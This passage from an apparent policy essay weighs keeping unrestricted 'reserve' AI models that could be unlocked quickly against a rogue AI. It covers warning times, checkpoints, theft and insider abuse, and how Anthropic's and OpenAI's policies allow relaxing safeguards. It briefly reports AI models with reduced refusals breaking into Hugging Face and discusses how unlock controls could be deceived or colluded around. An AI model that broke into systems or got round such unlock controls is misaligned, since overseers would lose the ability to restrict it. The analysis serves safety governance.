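With 10% of the compute, this takes a little over two years, and with 1%, about four and a half. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which puts the 10% case between 17 months and nearly four years. Carlsmith adds that progress could slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it with less compute, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

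By then, the rogue project would have a model about as good as the leader's was when the leader stopped. The leader would still have ten times as many chips, but the rogue project's smaller model would need only about a third as much compute per token. So the leader could run only about three times as many copies, unless it had learned the same methods.

Two years is long enough to unlock almost any withheld capability, but only if the developer knows about the project. Carlsmith thinks governments could monitor large data centres fairly well, because the chips come from a few suppliers and the sites need a lot of power. Research on better algorithms is much easier to hide. The developer could therefore have only a few days' notice of a model that took years to build.

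Developers can be slow to recognise such progress even in their own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement almost four months later, on 5 November. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted in a filing to investors that it did not always notice faster progress at once and might miss it again.

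Specialists outside the company were also surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on password-locked models, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A developer knows much less about a rival's unreleased models than about its own, so it should probably plan for a late warning.

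### What has to be ready beforehand

A developer that saves a checkpoint can quickly reverse even thorough erasure. Suppose it erases a subject from a finished model so completely that the model relearns it no faster than one that never knew it. An outsider with the published weights would have to train the model on the subject from scratch, but the developer could load the checkpoint it saved before the erasure, which takes the same time however thorough the erasure was. Each Beam checkpoint takes up 7.7 terabytes, which a storage system reading 10 gigabytes per second would load in about 13 minutes.

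The timing of the erasure matters. If the developer erased the subject after pretraining and then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, the checkpoint from before the erasure lacks those four weeks of training. The developer can avoid this by erasing the subject last, or by paying to put both versions through the later stages.

Checkpoints also go out of date. Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its earlier pace, so a model it set aside a year ago would now be well behind. A developer that wants a current reserve has to keep making new unrestricted versions.

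The developer needs the removed text to teach a model a subject that was filtered out of its training data from the start, and it also needs practice tasks if the model must learn skills. The training requires chips, so the developer should decide in advance which customers and experiments would lose computing power in an emergency.

A rehearsal would show whether an old model still runs on software the company has since rebuilt, and which steps depend on one person. The company then needs named people, with deputies, who can approve the change at night or during a holiday.

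A dangerous model needs protection even while it is unreleased. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, required safeguards for storing a sufficiently capable model as well as for deploying it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a similar rule from OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

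### Theft, insiders and untested models

Anyone who steals a model with suppressed abilities gets those abilities too. If the stolen file is the unrestricted version, the thief doesn't have to remove the refusals.

How much danger a reserve model adds depends on what the developer would otherwise have. If its ordinary model merely refuses dangerous requests, the developer already has to guard weights that contain the dangerous abilities, and a second version without refusals adds little risk. If it filtered hazardous biology out of its training data and then trained a full version for emergencies, it has created the model that filtering was supposed to prevent. The public model would still be safer, but a single theft of the full version could undo most of the benefit.

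A developer can encrypt the reserve, keep it on an isolated system and divide the key among several people. OpenAI encrypted a prototype after the July attack. These measures might add hours to the unlocking time, which could matter a lot in an attack that lasts a few days, though hardly at all with months of warning.

Insiders are harder to guard against, because some of them have to be able to use the reserve. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose AI can automate research stop even the employees with the most access from using it to cause a catastrophe. It mentions internal tools that are less restricted than public products, and says the controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally. In 2025, the company explicitly excluded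 sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard was meant to stop.

A reserve that can be unlocked quickly gives a few people the power to lift restrictions, which is the kind of power that controls on insiders are meant to limit. A company could require two or three named people to agree before unlocking it, and record everything they do with the model. That would make abuse harder, but those people could still collude, or an attacker could deceive them with a false alarm.

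An emergency also leaves the least time for testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face had reduced refusals, so a developer that unlocks a model to fight a dangerous AI could create a second dangerous AI. Testing the unrestricted version beforehand helps if the model already exists, but that version may still never have faced an opponent that tries to deceive it or take it over.

Siddiqui and colleagues want capability control, which they define as hard limits on what a model can do in any context, including when the person asking has good intentions. A reserve is incompatible with that goal because, by their definition, a limit that the developer can lift in an afternoon only suppresses the capability.

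A reserve might also increase the risks it is meant to guard against. If a company believes it needs a reserve for emergencies, it has a reason to train models that it considers too dangerous to release, and its rivals may do the same. Carlsmith worries about a related problem, that pauses could create an "overhang" of built-up progress that then reaches a society unprepared for it. Unlocking several companies' reserves at once could have a similar effect.

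### Company rules on giving up restraint

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic also thought the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force it to pause.

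Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise its key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have taken the commitments as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Critics see the change as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic. The list includes the change and a remark Calvin attributes to the company, that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of costly restraint, including the delay of Mythos and very strict filtering for biology.

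#### Anthropic's current rule

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, makes the remaining promise to delay depend on competitors. The promise applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, probably because of automated research. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

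If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay until it has. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but does not commit to doing so.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called the assessment uncertain. Anthropic may still meet the first condition for delay, since expecting a model that meets the threshold imminently would be enough. Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model is harder to find, because OpenAI's models have been close to Anthropic's in some outside tests. The promise to delay therefore probably doesn't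 bind Anthropic at present.

The policy contains no deadline or emergency procedure for lifting restrictions on a model. Anthropic's duty to delay ends if it loses a significant lead, but the policy doesn't then require anyone to remove a filter or load an old checkpoint. The closest procedure is the approval of risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve these reports and decide on the resulting plans. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' AI already poses, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

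A dangerous AI built by someone else would probably be a case of this kind, so an emergency could involve more decision-makers than usual. But Anthropic's policy lets it depart temporarily from the safeguards in a risk report if it records the departure and reports it later. That might let it lift a restriction briefly, but the policy doesn't specify who would decide or how quickly.

#### OpenAI's clause

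Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has a similar clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

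The clause sets conditions but no timetable. It covers the safeguards OpenAI requires when a competitor has been careless, and doesn't describe how to unlock a model for use against a dangerous AI. Confirming what another company has built could easily take longer than removing the model's refusals.
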